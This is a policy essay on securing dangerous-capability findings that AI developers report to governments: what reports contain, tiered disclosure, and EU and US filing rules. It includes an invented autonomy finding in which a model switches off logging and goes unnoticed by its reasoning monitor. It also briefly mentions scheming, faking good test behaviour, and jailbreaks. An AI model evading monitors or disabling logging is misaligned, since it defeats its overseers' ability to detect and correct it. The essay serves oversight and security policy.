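# Keeping Dangerous-Capability Findings Secure After They Are Reported to Governments

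## Why a report of a dangerous capability needs protection

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models for abilities that could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computers or run an AI system beyond human control. A dangerous-capability finding is a test result showing that a model can materially help with such harm, or may soon. Developers increasingly share these findings with governments, which have powers companies lack, such as ordering agencies to replace their encryption. The report is itself sensitive because it can be an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could enable harm. But it only works as a warning if someone able to act reads it.

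On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies had already told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, named no algorithms, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

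Few people know what is in the file behind that announcement, but thieves, journalists and rival companies would probably all want it. If the companies are right that no attack is imminent, a thief might gain less from the mathematics than from knowing about the announcement early. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared during the week of warnings, so anyone holding the file beforehand could have traded on it. A journalist would want the names of the algorithms, as well as the dates showing when each company knew and how long officials waited before warning anyone. The dates bear on official conduct, and a journalist could publish them without naming the algorithms. A rival company would learn how to get a model to do this kind of work, and would know before spending anything that the attempt can succeed.

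A hostile state probably has the most to gain. Intelligence services can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their systems to the new standards until the first half of 2027, even on a sharply accelerated schedule. In the meantime, even a slow and expensive attack would have plenty of targets.

Some of these findings don't need to be kept secret. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, openly describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme, and the other works against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in production, whereas the December weaknesses concern cryptography that people are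 using.

### What the tests measure

Biological tests mostly compare a model with a trained person. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, cites a benchmark on which frontier models had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists by 2025. Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, cautions that the benchmark measures knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. Companies try to close that gap by basing their thresholds on what particular people could do with a model's help. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the lower biological and chemical threshold if it significantly helps people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher threshold if it could stand in for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, whom a well-funded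 team would otherwise have to recruit to create something new.

To test cyber capabilities, testers give models real or simulated systems to break into. The top tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a model that can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out a novel attack given only a stated goal.

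Autonomy covers a less clearly defined set of concerns. OpenAI's middle tier for loss of control includes the ability to reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read the model's written reasoning. Anthropic also watches for models that could take over AI research. It will treat that threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation.

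The result is often more a judgment than a measurement. OpenAI starts with scalable tests that approximate the real danger. Some can help show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score does not prove that the model has crossed it, so the company also weighs evidence from expert red-teamers (people who try to make the model misbehave) and outside evaluators. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. A leaked summary could easily omit this reason and make the capability seem confirmed.

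### What a capability report contains

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for two internal documents, one on what the model can do and one on its safeguards. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both before recommending whether to deploy the model. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover capabilities, the ways a model might cause harm, and the measures against those harms together. Whatever the format, most of what a full report usually contains is about as useful to an attacker as to an official.

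| Part of the report | Use to an official | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and thresholds crossed | Judging urgency | Choosing which model to steal or misuse |
| Test tasks | Checking that the test measures real harm | Seeing which steps experts consider hard |
| Sample outputs | Confirming that the help is real | Direct use, if they include a working exploit or protocol |
| Elicitation methods | Repeating the result | Repeating the result |
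| Weaknesses of safeguards | Deciding whether release is safe | Getting past the safeguards |
| Planned fixes and dates | Knowing how long the exposure lasts | Knowing how long the exposure lasts |

Elicitation methods are the prompts, tools or extra training that testers use to draw out the most a model can do. They are the hardest item to categorize because an agency needs to know about them to interpret a test score, but a detailed description may come close to instructions for drawing out the dangerous capability. A score means little to an agency that does not know how hard the testers tried. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, since better tools may draw out more later.

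### How a finding escapes

Intruders can break into the network of the developer, the agency or a contractor and steal the report. Foreign hackers have already broken into the networks of several US agencies. Insiders can copy the report for money, for a foreign intelligence service or out of conviction. Careless staff can expose it by mistyping an email address, leaving a slide in a deck for the wrong meeting or pasting an excerpt into an unapproved program. A report can also get out lawfully. Anyone may request documents from a US federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. The first recipient may also lawfully send the report to another agency, a national laboratory or an ally, and often needs to, but carelessness by any one of these holders can then expose the finding.

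Outsiders might infer details of a secret finding from public statements, without any breach. On December 2, ONCD, NSA, and CISA (the White House cyber office, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency) acknowledged that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. In its guidance, the NSA told them to find and remove several methods not approved for government use, including some that websites use widely. On December 5, the companies added that the flaws were mathematical and did not affect the post-quantum standards. Nothing public shows that the NSA chose its list because of the secret finding. Still, a competent cryptographer could compare these statements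 and perhaps narrow down the affected methods more than the agencies or companies intended.

### When the people who could act never hear

Too much secrecy can also be a problem. In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) expected legal and operational barriers to cause some findings to be disclosed too early and others not at all. They proposed a coordinated reporting channel in response.

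Hersman's main example of poor information sharing comes from the summer of 2026. Anthropic had held back its Mythos model because of its hacking ability and given cyber defenders controlled access. On June 12 the US government forced the company to withdraw Mythos and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. Anthropic disputed the reason, saying the order was triggered by a narrow jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards). It restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement. Hersman thinks the two sides lacked a shared set of facts and made up the rules as they went.

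She expects biology to go worse. Cyberattacks are common, and companies and officials have some practice in discussing them, at least at the unclassified level. They have no established channel for discussing biological risks, and much of what the government knows about real attackers is highly classified. Few company employees hold clearances, and many are not US citizens. A developer that transmits a controlled finding also risks civil penalties and criminal liability, so saying nothing can look safer.

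*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that is about to let an AI system run its own research. Some employees see a threat to national security but do not know whom in government to contact, or when anyone would take them seriously. Because the case is invented, it shows how a warning could be lost but not how often that happens.

How much of a finding can be kept secret depends largely on how much the people responding to it must know. Network operators can replace their encryption without learning what is wrong with the old kind. A company that sells synthetic DNA, however, may have to know which sequences to look for, and telling every such company would come close to publication. Partial disclosure also has drawbacks. Caputo and colleagues describe cybersecurity experts struggling to tell how serious the December threat was, while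 a US official assured the public that nobody needed to hoard food.

### Three existing ways to handle dangerous knowledge

Governments protect sensitive information by classifying it. An official marks the information as damaging to national security if disclosed, and readers then need both a clearance and a need to know. A clearance is the government's formal decision, after a background investigation, that a person may see material up to a given level. Need to know means that a person's specific duties require this particular information, whatever their rank. Officials can reach a wider audience by redacting sensitive passages or writing a version at a lower classification level. The system suits knowledge that originates inside government, whereas AI findings originate in private companies. However, OpenAI accepts that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified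 setting.

Software engineers developed coordinated vulnerability disclosure for flaws in computer programs. The finder first tells whoever can fix the flaw, and everyone involved keeps it secret for an agreed period, called an embargo. The finder publishes when the fix is ready or the embargo ends. This works when an identifiable party can make a repair that removes most of the danger. But replacing cryptography across the internet takes far longer than issuing a software update. And although a developer can restrict its own model after a biological finding, no update will make people less vulnerable to a pathogen.

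Under export control, governments list the goods and technical know-how they consider dangerous and require a license to send them abroad. US law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A meeting at a frontier developer's own office could therefore need a license. The rules can apply because of what the information is, even if no official has marked it, so a company may have to work out for itself whether they cover a finding.

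### What developers promise governments

Anthropic's clearest commitment is that, at the higher of its two biological and chemical thresholds, it will identify the most worrying paths to a weapon, draft recommendations for detecting and responding to them, and share this work with policymakers. The commitment sets no conditions on how policymakers must protect it. Anthropic also publishes its Risk Reports, redacting sensitive details such as its training methods and the organizations it works with.

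OpenAI's promises follow its legal duties more closely. When it decides that a safety incident is reportable, it promises to gather the relevant information and send it to the appropriate authorities by the deadline. But testing can reveal a dangerous capability long before an incident occurs. OpenAI has also promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organizations to examine its Astra model, and to recommend security controls to outside testing partners for the riskier evaluations. These partners would at least receive security guidance along with access, but they are free to do less than OpenAI recommends.

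The industry's joint pledge is broader. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, September 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House plan centered on independent audits and internal controls, and that the framework remains self-regulatory.

Outsiders have trouble holding companies to their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. Scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18, and the frameworks often qualified the most important decisions with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". The study graded written commitments rather than conduct, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Anthropic's new Risk Reports disclose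 more of the company's reasoning, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

### Who receives findings today

In the United States, several government offices can receive a finding. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI-testing unit, offers voluntary sharing and unclassified evaluation. Another Commerce office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, took mandatory reports under Executive Order 14110 until the president revoked the order in January 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the office that received their cryptography findings, though ONCD, the NSA and CISA consulted the companies in assessing the threat. The administration also has a Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026)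 in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. California's frontier AI law separately directs reports of critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

The European AI Office is the main recipient of such reports in the European Union. Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice give it their safety frameworks and a Model Report on the safety and security of each of their most capable models.

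Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models, so it can produce findings as well as receive them. It already works with CAISI. Hersman proposes building on that relationship and later including Australia, Canada and New Zealand, provided the governments can manage the export-control problems.

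## Deciding what goes into the report

A developer's internal file on a dangerous capability records everything its testers did, and no single official needs all of it. Before sending anything, the developer should break the file into items, such as a score, a transcript or the name of an affected product, and decide what to do with each.

### Sorting item by item

A developer should include an item in the report only if someone can name a decision that depends on it. For example, an agency that warns water utilities about a software flaw has to know which product contains the flaw, but not how to exploit it. Developers rarely know everything an agency is working on, so they will sometimes omit something useful. They should list what they left out and why, so that officials can ask for it.

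The developer then has to work out what a leak of the item would enable. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, worry that leaked test results could help hostile actors acquire a capability, and that rival developers could cut corners on safety to catch up. They want protection to increase as a model gets closer to a dangerous capability, and they measure closeness by breaking the capability into the simpler skills it depends on. Their example is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers do not share. A model that can reason about how other people affect it has one of the early skills, and a model that can fake good behavior in tests is much closer to scheming.

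This scale helps a developer decide how carefully to handle a finding as a whole. It is less useful for individual items in the report, because a report on an early skill can include a hazardous transcript, and one on a very dangerous model can include a fairly harmless score.

Some items also stay dangerous much longer than others. A software exploit loses most of its value once everyone has installed the fix. In its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, suggested that companies share details of a weakness in their models more widely after patching it, or after a preset time such as 12 months. A deadline makes less sense for practical advice on making a pathogen, which will probably be just as useful to an attacker a year later. Each item therefore needs a date or event that triggers a review of its protection,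 and some biological items may never be released.

Finally, the recipient may not need a copy. Intelligence agencies write "tearlines", passages that give the substance of a secret report without its sources or methods, and Pistillo and Stix suggest that AI safety institutes do the same. When a summary is not enough, officials can inspect the item on the developer's machines under supervision. That leaves fewer copies to steal, but it makes the agency dependent on the developer, because officials have to ask again whenever they want to check a detail or show it to a colleague.

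### Three invented findings

Suppose a developer makes three findings while testing an unreleased model.

The biology finding comes from a controlled trial. Volunteers with undergraduate science degrees tried to work out why laboratory experiments on harmless microbes had failed. Those who could consult the model with its safeguards off did about as well as trained specialists. In a separate test with the safeguards on, the model refused nearly every dangerous request, but one tester found a jailbreak that still works.

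The cyber finding comes from a simulated water-treatment plant. Without human help, the model found a previously unknown flaw in a common controller (a small computer that runs pumps and valves) and wrote a working exploit. The manufacturer can produce a fix, but plants will need months to install it because they have to schedule shutdowns.

For the autonomy finding, testers gave the model 200 long research tasks while a monitor read its written reasoning. In six runs, the model switched off part of the system's logging and the monitor raised no alarm. The developer relies on the same monitor to watch AI agents already working inside the company.

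### Deciding who receives what

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) start with the recipients of a report and divide a developer's information into three categories. The first, development and deployment, covers how the company trains its models and what people use them for. The second, risks and harms, covers safety tests, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities. The third, mitigations, covers technical safeguards and the company's internal controls. Two appendices give examples for cybersecurity and biosecurity.

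| Category | Recipients | Cybersecurity examples | Biosecurity examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Government only | Training data and hardware; software components and their known flaws; data center locations; whether the model is meant for offensive or defensive work | Biology data used in training; methods for improving particular biological skills; tests of general biological ability; intended users |
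| Risks and harms | Government, participating developers and independent experts | Results of attempted break-ins; new flaws or malware the model has produced; thefts of the model; evidence that it can break cryptography or copy itself | How testers ran the evaluations, including added tools and training; evidence of dangerous abilities and how much they add to non-AI methods; records of misuse |
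| Mitigations | Government, participating developers and independent experts | Encryption, access controls, staff screening and audits; how users connect to the model | Data left out of training; refusal training; defenses against jailbreaks; customer checks; plans for responding to deliberate misuse |

Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient should be able to protect highly sensitive information, understand it, and act on it with adequate resources and legal authority, and should be independent enough to respond impartially. They acknowledge that governments will need time and talent to develop all these qualities, and suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each receive the findings in their own field. Independent experts from universities and civil society also need strong information security, expertise that government lacks, and a habit of looking for ways a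 system could fail or be abused.

Developers never receive the development and deployment category, and they receive other information only if they contribute some themselves. Kolt and colleagues intend this contribution requirement to encourage companies to join and to prevent free-riding. But a company's willingness to share doesn't show that it can keep a secret. A careless company could contribute something minor and receive something very dangerous in return.

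The scheme protects trade secrets better than it protects hazardous information. A list of training hardware goes only to government, whereas evidence that a model can break cryptography also goes to competitors and outside experts. If Anthropic and OpenAI had followed the scheme literally in December 2026, they would have had to share evidence of their cryptography findings with every participating developer. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a company might tell only some government bodies about dangerous capabilities. It would make sense to limit disclosure to competitors in the same way.

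They also don't define the boundary between the categories. They give the example of a technique for making a model behave as intended, which is both part of how the company builds the model and a way of reducing risk. They offer the appendices as illustrations rather than a precise definition, but the categories overlap in the biosecurity appendix too. It lists methods for improving a model's biological skills, or for connecting it to biological tools, as government only, but lists the extra training and specialized tools that testers use in a biological evaluation as open to all three groups. The elicitation method behind the biology finding could fit either description, so the developer would have to decide whether its competitors may see it. There is no appendix for autonomy, although self-replication appears in the cybersecurity one.

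The Frontier Model Forum's brief sorts the contents of biological evaluations into three groups by who would see them. Companies would publish the research question, the general method, the main results and the study's limitations. They would share full threat models (detailed accounts of how an attack might happen), in-depth methods and detailed analysis only within trusted networks, which can include government agencies and other developers. They would share specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets only with those who need them to make a decision.

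Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted to publish elicitation methods, but there was too little consensus, so the brief places the methods in the trusted-network tier. It suggests that companies could still publish how many hours testers spent or the general approach, such as giving the model tools.

According to the brief, the right tier can also depend on the result. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may choose to publish little more than the overall risk level. If a company claims that its model lacks a capability, some experts think it should disclose more than usual, because outsiders need to check the claim and the details are less open to misuse. A developer can draft its sorting plan before testing but has to review it after seeing the results.

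### What a Model Report must contain

Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* have much less freedom to leave things out. They must give the AI Office their Model Reports unredacted, except where national security laws require redactions, and the list of required contents is long.

A company must describe the model's design, training and expected uses, and supply its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything. It must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and what would undermine that judgment. It must also provide all evaluation results relevant to those risks and explain the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and, where applicable, how the model compares with people. The report also covers the safeguards and their limitations, the security measures, a high-level account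 of the company's plans to develop the model over the next six months, and any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The company must also report developments that materially change the wider risk landscape, such as a training technique that makes it much easier to train a model on computers in different places.

The Model Report, however, needs only a high-level description of the model's architecture. The company keeps a detailed description, along with fuller accounts of its evaluations and safeguards, for at least ten years and gives them to the AI Office on request. This is a sensible way to handle information that officials might need later but cannot yet connect to a decision.

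The company must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any run that matters to understanding a risk. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

Samples of the model's answers are probably the best evidence in the report. A score shows officials that a model passed a test, but an expert who reads the answers can see whether the advice would work, whether the graders were too lenient, and whether refusals lowered the score. Random selection prevents the company from choosing only flattering examples. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for published evaluation reports, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask for at least one example question and answer for each test. For full marks, the developer must also state whether the example is typical in difficulty and relevance to the threat.

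Samples are also the most hazardous part, because they can contain the help that the test was meant to detect. This is more likely with more capable models. If a fraction *p* of a model's outputs are dangerous, the chance that five random samples include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup>. When half the outputs are dangerous, that chance is about 97 percent. In the autonomy finding, where six runs in 200 went wrong, it is only about 14 percent, so five samples would probably miss a failure that rare. The separate duty to include runs that matter covers that gap, but it depends on the company recognizing which runs those are.

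Redaction can make a sample safer. McCaslin and colleagues show a biological example in which the developer has removed the pathogen's name and the procedure, leaving only notes on how many steps and words are missing. A reader can still judge how complex the task was, but not whether the answer was correct. When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then adds a statement to the public report. A receiving agency without its own biologists could likewise rely on a statement from an institute that has them.

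### Results with and without safeguards

An agency also needs to know which version of the model the testers used. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies test and report on both a version without safeguards and the version the public will use. Tests without safeguards estimate what a model could do for someone who steals it or gets past its safeguards, while tests of the public version show how often it refuses dangerous requests.

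Either result can mislead by itself. A model that refuses everything may still be very dangerous if someone steals it, and one that answers dangerous questions may be harmless because its answers are useless. In the second case, the company should still fix its safeguards before building a more capable model. If a model is dangerous but reliably refuses, the company may be able to offer it through a restricted online service, provided it prevents theft and does not let customers retrain the model freely. If the model is dangerous and complies, the company should not deploy it until it has stronger safeguards. The model in the biology finding is dangerous but mostly refuses, so officials who saw only the refusal rate would have little reason to ask about the developer's security.

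Bowen and colleagues tried the comparison on four models, all since superseded. They used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions to estimate what the models knew, then had a model rewrite questions as open-ended requests and kept 39 that a safety filter judged unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests, while o1 complied with 10 to 15 percent. If 60 percent accuracy counted as dangerous, GPT-4o would have needed stronger safeguards before any deployment, while o1 might have been suitable for a restricted service.

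These figures are more useful as an illustration of the argument than as a measurement of the models. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used multiple-choice questions mild enough that the public versions would answer them. They also present the 60 percent cutoff only as an example.

The main security objection is that a company may have to build a version of its model that never refuses just to obtain the second set of results. Anyone who stole that version would not need a jailbreak. Bowen and colleagues reply that strong security and restricted access can manage the risk, but that depends on how good the company's security is. The objection is weaker when a developer already keeps such a version for its own testing, and the agency can receive the results without the model. Bowen and colleagues also propose giving government agencies access to the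 version without safeguards. The objection is stronger against that proposal, because the added access gives thieves another way to steal the model.

The results could also help an attacker, because a large gap between the two versions reveals how much they would gain from a working jailbreak. Bowen and colleagues accept that companies may have to publish only whether a model crossed a threshold, and give the detailed results to government institutes in confidence. Signatories of the European Commission's code must include a similar comparison in their Model Reports, between the risks with safeguards in place and the risks when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

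### Sorting the three findings

A developer could sort the material for a report to a government agency into four tiers. The summary goes to everyone at the agency who works on the finding, and a separate annex goes only to named readers. The third tier stays on the developer's machines, where officials can inspect it. The developer withholds the fourth tier but lists what is in it.

| Item | Decision it informs | What a leak would enable | How long it stays dangerous | Tier |
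|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: overall trial result | Whether to prepare for misuse and seek conditions on release | Choosing this model to steal or jailbreak | Until similar models are widely available | Summary |
| Biology: kinds of laboratory work where the model helped most | Which defenses outside the company to strengthen | Seeing where the model is most useful | Years | Annex |
| Biology: full transcripts | Whether the advice was correct | Practical help, since techniques carry over from harmless microbes | Indefinitely | Viewing |
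| Biology: the jailbreak | Whether the safeguards are good enough for release | Getting past the safeguards | Until the developer fixes it, or longer if it works on other models | Viewing |
| Cyber: name of the controller | Whom to warn | Knowing where to look for the flaw | Until plants install the fix | Annex |
| Cyber: temporary protective steps | What plant operators should do now | Clues about the flaw | Until plants install the fix | Summary, in general terms |
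| Cyber: the exploit | Whether the flaw is real | Attacks on plants | Until plants install the fix | Viewing |
| Autonomy: six failures in 200 runs | Whether to question the company's internal use of the model | Little beyond embarrassment | Briefly | Summary |
| Autonomy: transcripts of the six runs | Whether the model evaded the monitor or made a mistake | Learning how to defeat the monitor | Until companies stop using similar monitors | Annex |
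| All three: elicitation methods | How far to trust the results | Repeating the results | While models with similar abilities are available | Effort in the annex; exact prompts and tools by viewing |
| All three: detailed architecture and training data | None yet | Helping competitors catch up | Until the design is outdated | Left out |

Some of these choices are debatable. The six autonomy transcripts could go in the viewing tier because they show how the monitor failed, but several experts may need days to work out what happened in a long run, which would be difficult during a supervised visit. The exploit is an easier case because officials can watch the developer run it on a test controller. The manufacturer will need more technical detail than the agency because it has to write the fix.

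A developer may also be tempted to overprotect items that make it look bad. Kolt and colleagues list damage to reputation among the reasons companies may hesitate to report. The failure rate in the autonomy finding is embarrassing but would help an attacker very little. Restricting it to a few named readers could keep it from the officials best placed to ask why the company still relies on that monitor.

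The AI Office would eventually receive more than these tiers allow. If the developer has signed the code and releases the model in Europe, it has to include random samples from the biology trial in its Model Report, so it cannot keep every transcript on its own machines. It can make those samples less hazardous only by designing the trial with that in mind. Using harmless microbes helps, although an expert reader might still learn something from the techniques.

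## Filing under European and US state law

A developer can choose its own tiers only where no law specifies what it must send and when. The European Union and California have such laws in force, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. All three laws restrict who may see a filing but are much vaguer about how the receiving office must protect it.

### When the EU filing is due

Before filing a Model Report, a company must notify the European Commission that its model poses systemic risk, the AI Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It must finalize its safety framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before release. Under the Commission's code, it then has five business days to show an unredacted copy to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission.

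A company must submit the Model Report by the time it places the model on the EU market, under Measure 7.7 of the code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. It can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, the company must send an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape. The interim report doesn't have to include test results or sample outputs, so for up to three weeks officials may have the company's conclusion without the evidence for it.

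A larger drawback of tying the deadline to release is that the code works poorly as an early warning system for unreleased models. In the hypothetical biology example, the developer could hold its finding for months before it had to send the AI Office a Model Report, and would never have to send one if it kept the model off the EU market. The code works better after release, when the company must update the report if something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, and send the update within five business days of approving it. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with exceptions for models that have not changed, are about to be replaced or are similar to ones already judged safe.

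Measure 7.7 mentions a public link or a "sufficiently secure channel" chosen by the AI Office. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* identify the channel as EU SEND, a platform through which companies must submit Model Reports, frameworks and incident reports. The Commission's competition department also uses the platform, and its page, *EU SEND*, lists encryption, checks that nobody has altered the file, two-factor login and traceability. These features make it harder to intercept a report or impersonate the sender, but they don't control what officials do with a report after downloading it.

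The code's exception for redactions required by national security laws does not cover commercial secrets or passages that the company itself considers too hazardous to send. A binding secrecy order from the company's home government would probably qualify, but an informal request from an intelligence agency probably would not. The measure uses the word "access", which need not mean a copy of the report, so a developer could ask the AI Office to inspect its most hazardous samples on the developer's own machines. Officials would have to agree to an exception to the instruction to use EU SEND.

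Companies report serious incidents separately and much faster. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The analysis of causes, including the inputs that produced the harmful output and any safeguards that failed, can come in a later report, due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. This order is sensible because officials get the warning early and the details most useful to an imitator later. But a test result is not an incident, so these rules would not speed up reporting of the biology finding.

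### What officials must do with a filing

Under the code, the AI Office will treat filings according to Article 78 of the AI Act. The article, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, requires authorities to protect trade secrets, public and national security interests, and the conduct of inspections and investigations. The reference to security matters because much of what makes a finding hazardous, such as a laboratory technique, may not be a trade secret.

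Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess risk and exercise their powers. This limits follow-up requests, such as one for another hundred transcripts. It does much less to shorten the Model Report, because signatories have already agreed to send a fixed set of information without being asked.

Article 78 also requires authorities to put "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" in place, but it does not specify what counts as adequate, whom the measures should keep out or who checks them. A company that considers the AI Office's security too weak can cite this requirement, but it has no specification to compare the office's systems with.

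Finally, authorities must delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. The Commission has five years from a violation to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, or longer if the case goes to court. Officials could reasonably say they need a Model Report for as long as they might have to prove it was misleading. A developer could ask them to delete the hazardous samples sooner and keep the rest, since a fining case is unlikely to depend on every transcript.

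Article 78 leaves authorities free to issue warnings and exchange information with each other, and under some conditions with regulators outside the EU. Its strictest rule applies when police or immigration authorities develop their own high-risk AI systems. The technical documentation must then stay on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it. Article 78 has no similar rule for a frontier model's most dangerous test results.

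### When the Commission runs its own tests

The European Commission can also produce findings itself by testing models. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how it runs these tests and conducts cases that may end in a fine. The regulation entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

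The Commission may demand as much access as the company's own employees have, which can include the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. It may also require the company to switch off any logging of what the testers do, as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

This power is justified because a company that could read the testers' prompts could train its model to pass the test, or work out what officials suspect. But logs are also one of the main ways to catch an insider. If a tester copied the weights or a dangerous transcript while the logs were off, the company might never find out. The regulation doesn't require the Commission to keep its own log instead. It would be sensible for the Commission to record the session and withhold the record from the company unless someone suspects a theft.

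Outside experts may run the tests on the Commission's behalf. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether they have, or have access to, information security protocols. The expert must keep "appropriate" protocols in place throughout the appointment and follow the same cybersecurity and deletion rules as officials. The Commission may dismiss an expert who fails to maintain adequate protection.

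This check is real but loose, because the regulation names no technical standard and requires neither an inspection of the expert's systems nor a security clearance. A university laboratory with a written policy might pass even if its network were insecure. Companies may object to an expert only on the AI Act's appointment criteria of expertise, independence and diligence, which leave no obvious room for an objection about weak security.

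### Confidential documents in a fining case

If the Commission accuses a company of breaking the AI Act, the company has a right to see the evidence. That evidence may include documents from rivals, business customers or outside evaluators, so a finding that one developer filed in confidence could become evidence in a case against another.

The accused company receives the documents cited in the accusations, with confidential passages removed. The full file goes only to a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whose names the company gives the Commission in advance. They may not be employees of the company or share anything in the file with it. If one of them takes a job with the company or a competitor during the investigation or the three years after it, they must report this and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. The Commission decides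 how long access lasts and can require the outsiders to read some or all of the file at its offices.

Reading at the Commission's offices would be the obvious choice for an exploit or a biological transcript. The European Commission wrote these rules mainly to protect commercial secrets. In exceptional cases it may withhold a document even from the named outsiders, if the likely harm to the party that submitted it outweighs the accused company's need to see it. That test omits harm to the public, although a leaked pathogen protocol might greatly harm the public while doing little damage to the company that submitted it. The Commission could perhaps rely on its wider duty to protect public security, but the regulation would be clearer if it required officials to weigh both kinds of harm.

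The Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify each claim of confidentiality, supply a redacted version and briefly describe what it removed. If the company doesn't respond, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, the company has one week to object. The Commission must then issue a formal decision and wait at least another week before releasing the information.

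Marking every page "confidential" is risky because the developer may later have to justify protecting each item by a deadline. If it has to reconstruct its reasons after two years, when the testers have left, it may lose protection for something hazardous. It can answer in time if it has already listed what each item could enable and how long it will stay dangerous.

The transmission rules require documents to be sent digitally, with a qualified electronic signature. The Commission accepts registered mail, and failing that hand delivery, only when digital transmission is impossible or exceedingly difficult. The rules make no exception for material that is too dangerous to send over a network. They also treat a document that contains malware as not received. If the Commission asked for evidence of the invented cyber finding and the developer attached the working exploit, the exploit could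 cause the submission to fail. The Commission must tell the sender and allow time to fix the problem, but a demonstration on the developer's machines would be safer and simpler.

### Public requests and classified files

EU residents and companies can request documents from the Commission under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's public-access law. The law covers documents the Commission has received as well as those it has written, so it applies to a Model Report. The Commission must refuse a request when release would undermine public security. It must also refuse when release would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure.

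A developer should therefore explain the public security risk of a hazardous passage and not just call it a trade secret. The public security exception is stronger because a public interest in disclosure cannot override it. If it isn't clear whether a company's document should be released, the Commission has to consult the company first. It can also release part of the document and withhold the rest.

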